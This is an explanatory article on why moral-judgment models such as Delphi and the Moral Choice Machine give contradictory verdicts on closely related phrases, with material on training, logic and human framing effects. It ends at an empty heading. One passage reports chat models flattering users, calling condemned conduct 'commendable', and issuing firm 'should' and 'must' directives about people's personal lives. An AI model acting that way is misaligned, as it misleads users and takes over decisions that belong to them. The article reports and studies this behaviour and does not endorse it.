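# Contradictory verdicts from moral-judgment models on closely related questions

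## How a moral-judgment model turns a phrase into a verdict

A moral-judgment model is a computer system that takes a short description of an act or situation and returns a moral verdict. The verdict is a label, usually good, neutral or bad, sometimes with a short comment such as "it's rude". Researchers built some of these models specifically to make moral judgments. Others are general chat models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which give moral verdicts when asked.

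Suppose someone types "not eating" into such a model and gets the verdict "bad", then types "fasting" and gets "good". Each verdict is plausible by itself, since going without food harms people and many religions honour fasting. Together they look wrong, because a person who fasts is not eating. A woman who skips lunch during a fast fits both descriptions, so the verdict on her conduct depends on which one the user typed. "Fasting" does suggest a purpose that "not eating" leaves open, and deciding whether this justifies the different verdicts takes some care. The example is invented, but real systems have produced very similar pairs.

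A flip is a change of verdict between two versions of a question. If the second version is a paraphrase, which rewords the question without changing its meaning, a flip is an error. A small change in wording can also alter the facts, and then a flip may be correct. Brittleness is a model's tendency to flip after small changes that should not affect the verdict.

### Delphi, from phrase to label

The best-known model built for moral judgment is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) put online in October 2021. Visitors could type in any situation, such as mowing the lawn at 3am (AI2, 2021), and the site returned a judgment. It received millions of queries within weeks. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the design, and a journal version followed in 2025. The researchers designed Delphi to predict how ordinary people would judge a situation,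 and they did not vouch for its judgments.

One of the researchers' own queries, "killing a bear to save a child", goes into a neural network that began as T5-11B, a Google language model that takes in text and produces text. T5-11B has 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its first training fitted them to the ways words occur together in a very large body of writing, and did not focus on morals.

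A second round of training, on six sets of common-sense questions about physical and social life, turned T5-11B into a model called UNICORN. This step was included because moral judgments often depend on ordinary facts. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues give the example of asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, which nobody can judge without knowing about live wires. The bear query likewise depends on knowing what bears do to children. But when the team left the step out, accuracy at telling bad acts from the rest fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%.

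Most of Delphi's moral training came from the third stage, on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations that the team assembled from existing datasets. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, had supplied the judgments, and their labels mix morality with manners and other kinds of approval. During training, the model receives a situation and produces an answer, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the crowdworkers' answer more probable next time. Delphi went through 400,000 of these adjustments in about three days.

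The team anticipated that wording might affect the results, so they added versions of the same situation in different grammatical forms, such as "eating pizza", "ate pizza" and "eat pizza", and turned statements into questions. These additions protect against changes in tense, punctuation and sentence form, but they don't link "fasting" with "not eating", because the two phrases share no words.

After training, the parameters stay fixed and the model can take a new query. It outputs a class label and a short free text. The label is positive, negative, or "discretionary", the team's term for neutral acts left to the individual. For the bear query, the text was "it's okay". Delphi can also take a whole moral claim, such as "women cannot be scientists", and return agreement or disagreement with a comment.

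At no point in this process does the program look up a rule about killing, or check what it returned a minute earlier for "killing a bear". Each query is a fresh calculation on a different string of words. Where two verdicts fit together, they do so because training happened to push both in compatible directions. (A later hybrid version of Delphi does compare related verdicts before it answers.)

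### When a few words should change the verdict

Jiang and colleagues use three phrases about killing a bear to show what they wanted from Delphi. It returned "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". The last two phrases differ by a single word, and most people would want that word to change the verdict, so a model that gave all three phrases the same verdict would be consistent but would judge poorly.

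Delphi judged mowing the lawn late at night to be rude, but okay "if you live in the middle of nowhere". To test whether it responded to context this well beyond a few good examples, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations, starting from simple acts and adding or altering the context. They report that Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly. GPT-3, a general language model released by OpenAI in 2020, was correct on 75.4% at best and tended to keep its first verdict as the context grew more complicated.

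So some sensitivity to wording was part of the design, and visitors soon found cases where it produced bad verdicts. The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) reported that the model judged "having an abortion" to be "okay" but "aborting a baby" to be "murder". Of the published examples, this is the most similar to the fasting pair, because the two phrases, one clinical and one accusing, commonly refer to the same act but received opposite verdicts.

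Other examples from those weeks are of different kinds. The AI Weirdness blog post *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo* reported that the theft was judged wrong, but okay if it was "a really awesome giraffe". The second phrase adds a fact, but one with no bearing on whether theft is acceptable. The New York Times article *Can a machine learn morality?* (Metz, 2021) described a test by the psychologist Joseph Austerweil, in which Delphi approved of killing one person to save 100 others but disapproved of killing one to save 101. If the number matters morally, saving 101 should be easier to justify than saving 100. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reported that "becoming a robot" was judged bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. This is weaker evidence, since a cyborg is still partly human and someone could defend the distinction.

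People shared these anecdotes because they were funny or alarming, so they don't show how often Delphi's verdicts flipped on ordinary questions. The software also changed over time. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, some of the most inconsistent judgments disappeared as the site moved from version 1.0 to 1.0.4. Two verdicts that a visitor collected some weeks apart might therefore conflict only because of an update.

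### What 92.8% agreement measures

Delphi's headline figure is 92.8% agreement with crowdworkers, which seems inconsistent with the giraffe example. This is partly because the test situations came from the same sources as the training data, whereas visitors to the site were often trying to make it fail. The figure also measures something narrower than it seems to.

To obtain it, the team took 1,000 test items for each of Delphi's two kinds of question. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's short texts was plausible, and the majority decided. Delphi scored 91.2% on described situations and 94.3% on moral claims, which average to 92.8%. "Plausible" is a generous standard. When the team instead measured how often Delphi's class label for a situation (good, neutral or bad) exactly matched the recorded one, the result was 80.4%. It rose to 93.5% when they counted good and neutral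 as one class. They had a fair reason to merge the two, since the line between a good act and a merely harmless one is often vague (their example is eating apples), but the merged score hides every confusion between good and neutral.

The test scores each item separately. If it contains both "not eating", which crowdworkers have marked bad, and "fasting", which they have marked good, a model that reproduces both labels gets full marks, even if the two verdicts contradict each other. A model that gave both phrases the same verdict would lose a mark. Human raters also check one verdict at a time. A rater who sees only "fasting" can reasonably find "it's good" plausible, and a rater who sees only "not eating" can find "it's bad" plausible, so neither has a reason to notice the clash.

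A model can also be consistent without being accurate. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues scored a procedure that gives every situation the most common of the three labels. Its verdict never changes with the wording, and it is right 40.6% of the time. A high score on single items does not show that a model's verdicts are consistent with each other. Accuracy does limit how often a model can contradict itself, but calculating that limit requires knowing how the test items pair up, which the overall accuracy figure does not include.

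The crowdworkers whose judgments Delphi learned to predict were mostly educated white Americans. The team acknowledged this, and listed inconsistency among the system's faults from the start. They wrote in the journal version that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions. By then, the website had long carried a warning against using its output as advice.

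Advice was only one possible use of Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues also built into other software. In one experiment, a story-writing program proposed several sentences at each step, and Delphi's scores determined which one went into the story. Other researchers used Delphi to steer game-playing programs away from harmful actions. Nobody reads the verdicts in such systems, so a sentence could be rejected merely because of how it was worded without anyone noticing.

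### Getting a verdict from a chat model

People now mostly take such questions to general chat models. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, about 45% of the 121 participants said they sought a chatbot's advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and only 12% said they never did. Because 87% of the participants used chatbots for some purpose at least a few times a week, the share of the general population that seeks such advice this often may well be lower. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that most people would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, but that their attitudes change once they see how good the guidance can be.

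Users who ask for a moral judgment often get a firm answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined real conversations, describes users who asked "is this okay" or "am I doing the right thing" about their spending, dating or drug use, and got replies telling them what they "should" and "must" do. In the longest cases, this went on for 200 exchanges or more.

Verdicts from chat models are hard to compare because the models reply in paragraphs. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports on a study of 11 chat models that used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One person had found no bins in a park and hung their rubbish from a tree. The most popular human answer condemned this. ChatGPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. The reply has no label, so someone has to decide whether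 praise for the intention counts as a verdict of "good" on the act.

Researchers usually restrict the answer by describing the situation, listing the permitted options and asking the model to choose. A chat model normally picks its words with an element of chance, so the same question can get different answers, and a single reply is weak evidence. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) uses the standard remedy, which is to ask each question many times and count how often the model chooses each option. Replies such as "I would choose option A" and plain "A" counted as the same answer. The researchers considered a model certain if it kept choosing the same option, regardless of how confident its wording sounded. They then rephrased the questions and compared the counts.

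Counting a model's verdicts over repeated runs shows how strongly they contradict each other. If a model answers "good" to "fasting" 19 times out of 20 and "bad" to "not eating" 11 times out of 20, its most frequent verdicts conflict, but the second is close to a coin toss. If it gives each verdict 19 times out of 20, the contradiction is strong.

Researchers can also get a verdict without having the model write a reply. Jiang and colleagues did this with GPT-3 by joining each situation to a sentence expressing each possible label. The verdict was the label whose combined text was least surprising according to the model's own probabilities. They also tried the more familiar method of showing GPT-3 some worked examples and letting it write the answer.

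The two methods gave different results for the same model. GPT-3 separated bad acts from the rest with 52.3% accuracy by the probability method, 67.8% after three examples and 68.9% after thirty. Its parameters were identical throughout, so the method alone must have altered many verdicts. A researcher who compares "not eating" with "fasting" therefore has to present both phrases to the model in exactly the same way. Otherwise, a difference in verdicts may come from the instructions rather than the phrases.

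## Whether "not eating" and "fasting" ask the same question

Everyone who fasts goes without food, but many people go without food for other reasons. They may be ill, have no money for food, be on hunger strike, or be children whose parents neglect them. "Not eating" therefore covers more people than "fasting". Whether a model may give the two phrases different verdicts depends on how this difference affects the moral question, which logic can only partly settle.

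### What logic requires of two verdicts

A description and its paraphrase, such as "fasting until sunset" and "keeping a fast until the sun goes down", are true in exactly the same situations. If a model judges one "good" and the other "bad", at least one verdict is wrong, and an observer can know this without knowing which. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) reason the same way about people, arguing that someone who often reaches contrary judgments on equivalent descriptions can't be reliable, whatever the right judgments are.

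"She is fasting" entails "she is not eating", but the reverse doesn't hold. Whether "bad" for not eating contradicts "good" for fasting depends on what "bad" means when a model returns it for a general phrase. If it means that every case of not eating is wrong, then fasting is wrong too, and the verdicts contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, an entry on the logic of obligation and permission, gives an example of the same form: if it is impermissible to kill your mother, it is impermissible to kill her gently, or while dancing. But hardly anyone would read "bad" so strictly for "not eating", since that would make it wrong not to eat between meals. The natural reading is that not eating is normally bad, which allows for exceptions.

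Approving of fasting, the narrower description, doesn't imply approving of not eating in general either. Standard deontic logic contains a principle that *Session 2*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, calls inheritance: if A logically implies B, then "it ought to be that A" implies "it ought to be that B". This often gives the right result, as when a patient who ought to fast before an operation ought not to eat. But the notes give the case of Peter, who has been robbed and ought to be helped. Helping a robbed man implies that someone robbed him, so by this principle the robbery ought to have happened, which is absurd.

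Contradiction is simplest when both questions are about the same act. "Is it wrong to fast today?" and "Is it acceptable to fast today?" need opposite answers. Verdicts on two acts that exclude each other, such as eating lunch and not eating lunch, can agree because many acts are optional. The entry on deontic logic gives the example of a faculty meeting that you may attend or skip, even though your choice matters. A model that labels both eating lunch and skipping it neutral has made no mistake. If it labels both forbidden, no permissible option remains, which standard deontic logic rules out.

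Many other pairs are merely similar. "Fasting" and "dieting" share a topic and some vocabulary, but neither entails the other, so their verdicts can differ without contradiction. In a contrast pair, the wordings are close but a morally relevant fact differs, so the verdict should change. Delphi, for example, rated killing a bear as acceptable only when it was done to save a child.

### The case a bare phrase brings to mind

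"Not eating" doesn't specify who isn't eating, why, or for how long. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, criticise Delphi's whole approach partly because it uses short texts like this in place of real situations, and a phrase without a subject has to apply to anyone. They also cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper, so even a full written description may leave out something that affects the judgment.

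A crowdworker asked to label "not eating" has to imagine somebody, perhaps an anorexic teenager or a child refusing dinner. The label is then a verdict on that imagined case. A little arithmetic shows how much this can explain. Write v(c) for the verdict on a fully described case c, with +1 for good and −1 for bad, and p(c | phrase) for how strongly the phrase suggests that case. The verdict on the bare phrase is then the weighted sum

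V(phrase) = Σ p(c | phrase) × v(c).

Suppose a judge considers only two kinds of case, a safe and chosen fast, scored +1, and a harmful lack of food, scored −1. If "not eating" suggests these cases with weights of 30% and 70%, the weighted sum is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the verdict is "bad". If "fasting" suggests them with weights of 90% and 10%, the sum is +0.8 and the verdict is "good". The numbers are invented, and no model literally computes this sum, but the example shows how a judge can score each case the same way both times and still give verdicts that seem contradictory.

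The word "bad" can also mean different things in the two answers. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. It returned "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee as a Mormon and for drinking coffee while pregnant, although the objection is religious in one case and medical in the other. Likewise, the verdict on "not eating" may be about health and the verdict on "fasting" about devotion. Both could be true of a diabetic person on a religious fast. In that case, the problem is that the labels are too coarse to show that the verdicts answer different questions.

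### The best defence of the model

"Fasting" implies that a person chose to go without food, had a purpose, and will stop at some point. A good judge would consider all of this, because choice separates a fast from deprivation, the purpose may be morally admirable, and the limit keeps the fast safe. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used "thick description" for accounts of human activity that include intention and purpose, not just bodily motion. In that sense, "fasting" is a thick description of what "not eating" describes thinly.

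The defence is stronger when we consider ordinary conversation. People communicate more than their sentences strictly mean, and philosophers call the extra suggestion an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates this with someone who is asked about a party and replies "I have to work". The listener concludes that she isn't coming, although her sentence would still be true if she came. In another of its examples, a speaker reports that Gerald asked three questions at a talk. If he asked four, the report is misleading but still true, because he did ask three.

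"He's not eating" works in a similar way. A speaker who knew that the man was keeping a religious fast would normally mention it, because it would explain why he isn't eating. A listener who hears only "he's not eating" concludes that there is no such explanation and starts to worry. So the phrase is literally true of a man who is fasting, but in conversation it suggests that he isn't. A speaker can cancel that suggestion, and the worry, by adding "it's Ramadan".

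A model may or may not pick up such suggestions in any particular phrase. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi questionnaire items and found that it almost always agreed with statements such as "Sometimes I am proud of my country". It apparently treated "sometimes" as part of "always", where people would hear "sometimes but not always". Delphi was logically correct but missed the implicature. A different verdict on "fasting" could therefore come from a sensible inference about the likely case, or just from the pleasant words that usually appear near "fasting". One pair of bare phrases isn't enough to tell which.

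### Four cases with the facts fixed

We can tell them apart by describing the whole case and then changing only the word. In the formula above, this puts all the weight on a single case, so V(phrase) equals v(c), and any remaining difference comes from the wording.

| Case | With "not eating" | With "fasting" | Defensible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious fast | A healthy woman is not eating between dawn and dusk, as her religion asks. She drinks nothing either, and has a meal after dark. | A healthy woman is fasting between dawn and dusk, as her religion asks. She drinks nothing either, and has a meal after dark. | Good or neutral |
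| Blood test | A man is not eating for the twelve hours before a blood test, on his doctor's instructions. | A man is fasting for the twelve hours before a blood test, on his doctor's instructions. | Good or neutral |
| Eating disorder | A woman with an eating disorder, already dangerously underweight, is not eating today because she wants to lose more. | A woman with an eating disorder, already dangerously underweight, is fasting today because she wants to lose more. | Bad, in the sense of harmful to her, without blame |
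| No money | A man is not eating today because he has no money for food. | A man is fasting today because he has no money for food. | Neutral as something he does, though his situation is bad |

People will disagree about the last column. A believer may call the religious fast good while an atheist calls it neutral, and both positions are consistent. But neither can consistently call it good in one wording and bad in the other. The woman, her reasons, her health and her dinner are the same in both, so no difference in choice, purpose or limit can justify different verdicts. Switching between good and bad is therefore a contradiction here, and so is moving from good to neutral if the labels are exclusive, though a much milder one.

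The table includes the sentence about drinking because many dawn-to-dusk fasts forbid water, while a person who is "not eating" may still drink. Without that sentence, the "fasting" version would describe a stricter practice, and someone could reasonably defend the differing verdicts by saying that the facts had changed. Small differences in meaning like this are common in pairs that look equivalent at first.

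The man with no money is a weaker test case. Most speakers would say that he isn't fasting, because he didn't choose to go without food, although doctors use the word more loosely when they call a blood sample taken on an empty stomach "fasting". An unusual verdict may therefore be a reaction to a sentence that sounds ironic or wrong. A verdict of "good" would still be alarming, since it would amount to praising him for being unable to afford food. But an argument that a model contradicts itself should rest on the other three cases.

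The pattern across the whole table is more informative than any single pair. A model that returns "good" for everything in the "fasting" column and "bad" for everything in the "not eating" column is responding to the wording. If the verdicts vary from case to case but agree between the two wordings, the model is responding to the facts, and its different verdicts on the bare phrases probably reflected a reasonable guess about what the user meant.

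### Words that describe and approve at once

A word's connotation is the approval or disapproval it carries beyond what it describes. Philosophers have studied this most closely in thick concepts, Bernard Williams's 1985 term for concepts such as "generous", "cruel", "selfish" and "courageous". Calling an act selfish criticises it and also implies that the person put themselves ahead of others. Thin concepts, such as "bad" and "wrong", evaluate an act but describe almost nothing about it.

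Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning or only tends to accompany its use. This matters for the table because, if approval were part of what "fasting" means, "she is fasting" would already include the claim that her conduct is good in some way, and the two wordings of the religious fast would not be equivalent.

Philosophers test for this by trying to remove the evaluation and seeing whether the sentence still sounds right. The entry on thick concepts gives the example of saying that mocking an insecure person for fun is cruel but not bad in any way, which sounds close to self-contradictory. "She's fasting, and there's nothing good about it" sounds ordinary. By this test the approval in "fasting" is only a connotation, and a model's verdict that depends on it is based on something the description doesn't contain. The result fits a finding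 by Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter, reported in the entry, that people drop the evaluation more easily from positive thick words than from negative ones, so the disapproval in "starving herself" would probably be much harder to remove.

A word's connotation also depends on context. "Frugal" is usually praise, but it becomes a criticism when it describes someone whose main job is to be hospitable. "Fasting" could also become a criticism if the person were pregnant or about to run a marathon. A model that always associated "fasting" with approval would not account for this.

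A question can convey an attitude even though it asserts nothing. People who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", and according to the entry, they are just as reluctant to ask "Is Isolde chaste?" or to say that she might be. So asking whether it is wrong to starve yourself for God conveys some disapproval that asking about fasting for God does not.

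Philosophers disagree about whether the two versions of some pairs are equivalent. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If Foot was right, a model that judged that description neutral but "rude" bad would contradict itself. Critics usually reply with a word whose values many people reject, such as "lewd". Someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and refuse to condemn it as lewd. A researcher who builds test pairs from such words has to take a side, which is a good reason to prefer words like "fasting", where the approval is easy to separate from the description.

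### How far wording moves people

People are also sensitive to wording when they judge acts. *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies in which 1,906 US residents read statements containing either an agreeable or a disagreeable term for the same thing. *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) gives the example of Emily, who worked at either a "meat processing plant" or a "slaughterhouse". Participants judged actions more favourably when the agreeable term was used, and regarded both kinds of statement as largely truthful.

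The last of the four studies resembles the table above. Some participants received only the statement, while others also received facts about the events. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023), a dissertation covering eight experiments and 4,828 participants, reports that the facts weakened the effect of the wording but did not remove it. This suggests that people react to loaded words partly because they reasonably infer missing facts from them and partly because of the words themselves.

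*Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports similar results for more serious conduct. In experiments with 3,081 participants, softer labels for bribery and fraud made the offences seem less severe and reduced the wish to punish. The effect shrank but did not disappear when participants had to translate the softer label into plain terms.

The most famous demonstration uses no loaded words of this kind. In the disease problem, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), participants choose between two programmes for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. In one version, they can choose a programme that will save 200 people or a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 participants, 72% took the certain option. In the other version,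 400 people will die under the certain option, and the gamble gives a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but only 22% took the certain option in the second.

Different people saw the two versions, so the 50-point gap gives only the minimum share of people who would change their choice with the wording. If the groups were alike, that share is somewhere between 50% and 94%. The lower figure assumes that everyone who changes does so in the same direction, and the upper one that as many people as possible move against the trend. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier review for treating differences between groups as the share of people who change, which led it to conclude that about 80% of people's moral intuitions do not change with the framing.

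Their meta-analysis pools 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described a moral choice once in positive terms and once in negative terms without changing the expected outcome. In the studies that compared separate groups, the average effect was d = 0.50, meaning that the groups' averages differed by half a standard deviation. Correcting for journals' preference for striking results lowered the estimate to 0.22. With bell-shaped scores, a d of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group would score above a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect. Framing therefore typically has a small but real effect on moral judgment, and the disease problem is an extreme example.

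Philosophers replied to early findings of this kind that the participants were lay people, and that trained philosophers might do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by changing the order in which people read moral dilemmas. The order affected professional philosophers about as much as everyone else.

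*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports a larger experiment, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. On the first problem of the disease type, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of people dying, and 32% when they were worded in terms of people being saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Neither the instruction to reflect nor any level of expertise that the researchers could identify made the effect of wording smaller.

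The same participants judged dilemmas about a runaway boxcar. In one, a person throws a switch that diverts the boxcar from five people towards one. In another, a person pushes a hiker into its path to save the five. The share of participants who rated the two acts the same was 24% when the switch case came first and 45% when it came second. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the switch case the same as its partner (either the push or a version with a trapdoor) rose from 26% to 56%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say the overall result surprised them because they had expected real experts' judgments to stay stable.

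Even here, someone can dispute that the questions are the same. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400. On that reading, it makes sense to choose the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, just as it can make sense to judge "fasting" and "not eating" differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the pattern should then have been equally strong when a problem came second, since its wording was the same, but choices moved closer to an even split after people had seen a similar problem in the opposite terms. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open that some other reading might make the answers rational.

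### Whether human inconsistency excuses a model

Ethics professors give different answers to the same question, which partly excuses contradictions in a model that learned from crowdworkers when its output describes what people think. A survey that found approval of "fasting" and disapproval of "not eating" would be accurate if people respond that way, and correcting the result would make it false. But Talat and colleagues argue that a model that returns "it's bad" is giving instructions rather than describing opinions. Conflicting judgments are useless as guidance because nobody can follow both.

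McDonald and colleagues present framing effects as evidence that moral judgments are unreliable and may need independent support before anyone trusts them. They don't treat the human results as a standard to aim for. The flaw is easier to forgive because it is widespread among people, but that doesn't make the contradictory verdicts true.

People can also partly remedy such contradictions because they remember what they just said. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that ratings of the switch case tend to match whichever case came before it, which produces the order effect but also looks like an attempt to be consistent. A person who has just condemned "not eating" and then hears about a fast can notice the conflict and reconsider. Delphi, which answered each query in isolation, couldn't do this, and a chat model in a new conversation usually can't either.

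Another reply to the excuse is that an algorithm is a policy, not a person. One person's inconsistent advice reaches a few acquaintances, and the next adviser will make different mistakes. A widely used model gives the same verdict, or at least the same odds of each verdict, to everyone who types the same words, so its developer has in effect decided in advance how it will treat every phrase. If a hospital's rules admitted people who came to "call on" a patient but turned away people who came to "visit" one, the fact that nurses are inconsistent too would not justify the rules.

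Talat and colleagues' argument about responsibility supports this point, though they don't put it in terms of policy. Crowdworkers can answer for the judgments they make, but once a model has recombined those judgments into a new verdict, no particular person is responsible for it, and the person who receives it has nobody to argue with. They could at least challenge a human adviser to explain a contradiction.

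The policy argument has limits, since real policies also contain arbitrary lines, which people tolerate because drawing no line would be worse. It does justify checking a model for contradictions before release, which is possible for a policy but never for a friend's opinions.

Human performance may still be the right comparison for someone deciding whether to consult a model, because the alternative is often another person. If a model flipped on fewer pairs than people do, it could be the more consistent adviser. Existing experiments can't easily settle this. Of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues collected, only 19 contributed results from people who had seen both versions. Results from separate groups give only a range of possible flip rates, such as 50% to 94% for the disease problem. A fair comparison would need the same people and the same model to judge the same fixed pairs.

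It would also need to consider how much harm the errors do. McDonald and colleagues observe that how much unreliability is tolerable may depend on the harm mistakes cause. A flipped verdict in the blood-test case would do little harm, since the man has his doctor's instructions. But a woman with an eating disorder may well call what she is doing "fasting", and a verdict of "good" would encourage her to continue.

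## How training ties verdicts to particular words

A model that approves of a dangerous fast has usually learned that people mostly use the word "fasting" for conduct they respect. But ordinary training doesn't compare the model's verdict on "fasting" with its verdict on "not eating". The explanation starts with the loss, the number that training minimizes.

### One description at a time

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the recorded answers. Talat and colleagues write out the loss that developers of a system like Delphi would presumably use. The training data consist of N items, each pairing a description s with a person's judgment j, and the loss is

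L = −Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ), summed over n = 1 to N.

Here p(jₙ | sₙ) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded judgment. With natural logarithms, an item adds 0.11 to the loss if that probability is 90% and 2.30 if it is 10%.

Each term in the training loss contains only one description and its label. Suppose "fasting" is labelled good and "not eating" is labelled bad. A model that gives each recorded label a probability of 90% has a total loss of 0.21 on the two items. A model that avoids the contradiction by giving "good" a probability of 90% for both has a total loss of 2.41, more than eleven times as much. To penalise the contradiction, the loss would need a term containing both descriptions, and somebody would have to specify which descriptions belong together.

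If the labels were consistent and a model reproduced them all, its verdicts on those items would be consistent too, so the loss doesn't itself favour contradictions. But a model also has to judge phrases that nobody labelled, and the loss doesn't check its verdicts on those. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that systems of this kind often have no specific mechanism to enforce consistency.

### A model made of word weights

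A toy model makes the process easier to follow. It stores one number for each word, adds up the numbers in a phrase, and returns "good" if the total is above zero and "bad" if it is below. Suppose that after some training the weights are −0.5 for "skipping", +0.1 for "meals" and +0.6 for "fasting". Then

score("skipping meals") = −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4

score("fasting") = +0.6

and two phrases that can describe the same day get opposite verdicts.

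The weights come from ordinary uses of the words. "Skipping" also occurs in "skipping work" and "skipping school", which most people mark as bad, while "fasting" occurs mainly in descriptions of religious devotion. The formula p(good) = 1/(1 + e^−score) turns the scores into probabilities of 40% for "skipping meals" and 65% for "fasting".

Suppose the next training item is "fasting", labelled good. To reduce the loss, the program raises the weight of each word in the phrase by a small step size times (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right label. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of "fasting" rises from 0.6 to about 0.635. The weights of "skipping" and "meals" don't change, because neither word is in the phrase.

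The next item is "skipping work", labelled bad. If "work" has a weight of zero, the model gives "good" a probability of 38%, so both weights fall by about 0.038. This lowers the weight of "skipping" to −0.538 and the score of "skipping meals" to −0.438, although the item had nothing to do with food. Both labels were sensible, but together they have widened the gap between the near-synonyms' scores.

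A neural network is more flexible than the toy model. Delphi returned "it's dangerous" for mixing bleach with ammonia, but "it's expected" for doing so to produce chloramine in the lab. The toy model could produce both verdicts only by giving "lab" a large positive weight, and it would then score eating lunch in the lab higher than eating lunch. A network represents each word as a long list of numbers and recalculates that list at each layer based on the surrounding words, so "lab" can make one verdict more favorable and another less so.

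Because the same parameters produce all of a network's verdicts, a training step on "fasting" also changes its verdicts on phrases that it represents similarly, even if they share no words with "fasting". This is the best reason to expect some consistency when the loss doesn't require it, and it explains how Delphi could judge new situations at all. But the network learned its representations from how people use words. "Fasting" probably appears in contexts more like those of "praying" than those of "not eating", even though fasting rules out eating and praying doesn't.

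### The Moral Choice Machine

One system used this kind of similarity to produce moral scores without any moral labels. Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues presented a version for single verbs in *The Moral Choice Machine* (2019). Schramowski, Turan and colleagues extended the method to phrases such as "kill time" and "kill people" in a longer 2020 paper with the same main title.

Both versions use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns any sentence into a list of 512 numbers, which work like coordinates. Its training on forums, news, Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites places sentences with similar meanings near each other. The researchers measure nearness by the cosine of the angle between two sentences' coordinates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For a question such as "Should I kill people?", the score is

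score = cos(question, "Yes, I should") − cos(question, "No, I should not").

A positive score means the question lies closer to the "yes" answer. Because phrasing affects the score, the program scores ten versions of the question, including "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?", and averages the results.

Many of the results look sensible. "Greet my friend" scored +0.036, "kill time" +0.009 and "kill people" −0.047. But "eat animal products" scored −0.061, lower than "kill people", and "marry a man" scored the same as "kill people". "Torture prisoners" scored slightly above zero. "Eat meat" scored −0.049 and "be vegetarian" −0.046, both well below the level of about −0.02 that separated good verbs from bad ones in the same study. Taken as verdicts, these two scores rule out nearly every diet, much like forbidding both eating lunch and skipping it.

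Schramowski and colleagues also found that they could easily raise the system's score for a harmful act by describing the victims with pleasant adjectives. "Harm people" scored −0.058, and "harm good people" −0.035. The score kept rising as they added more adjectives, until "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" reached +0.019, slightly above "travel to Finland". If the victims' character matters at all, harming kinder people should be worse.

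The researchers interpret their results as evidence that ordinary text contains a recoverable record of human moral choices. They compared the scores of 100 verbs with how much closer each verb lies to pleasant words such as "rainbow" and "cuddle" than to unpleasant ones such as "cancer" and "vomit". The correlation was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker support than it seems, partly because the verbs were the 50 most pleasant and 50 most unpleasant in the vocabulary, and leaving out the middle tends to inflate a correlation. A score that tracked only pleasantness would also correlate highly, and the adjective test suggests that pleasantness explains a good deal of the result.

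The scores also depended on the text used to train the encoder. After the team retrained it on religious books and national constitutions, "go to church" ranked 11th of 127 actions, while "be moral" ranked 121st. The team suggested that further training on labelled moral judgments might correct such errors. Delphi, released the following year, was trained on such judgments.

### What the labels record

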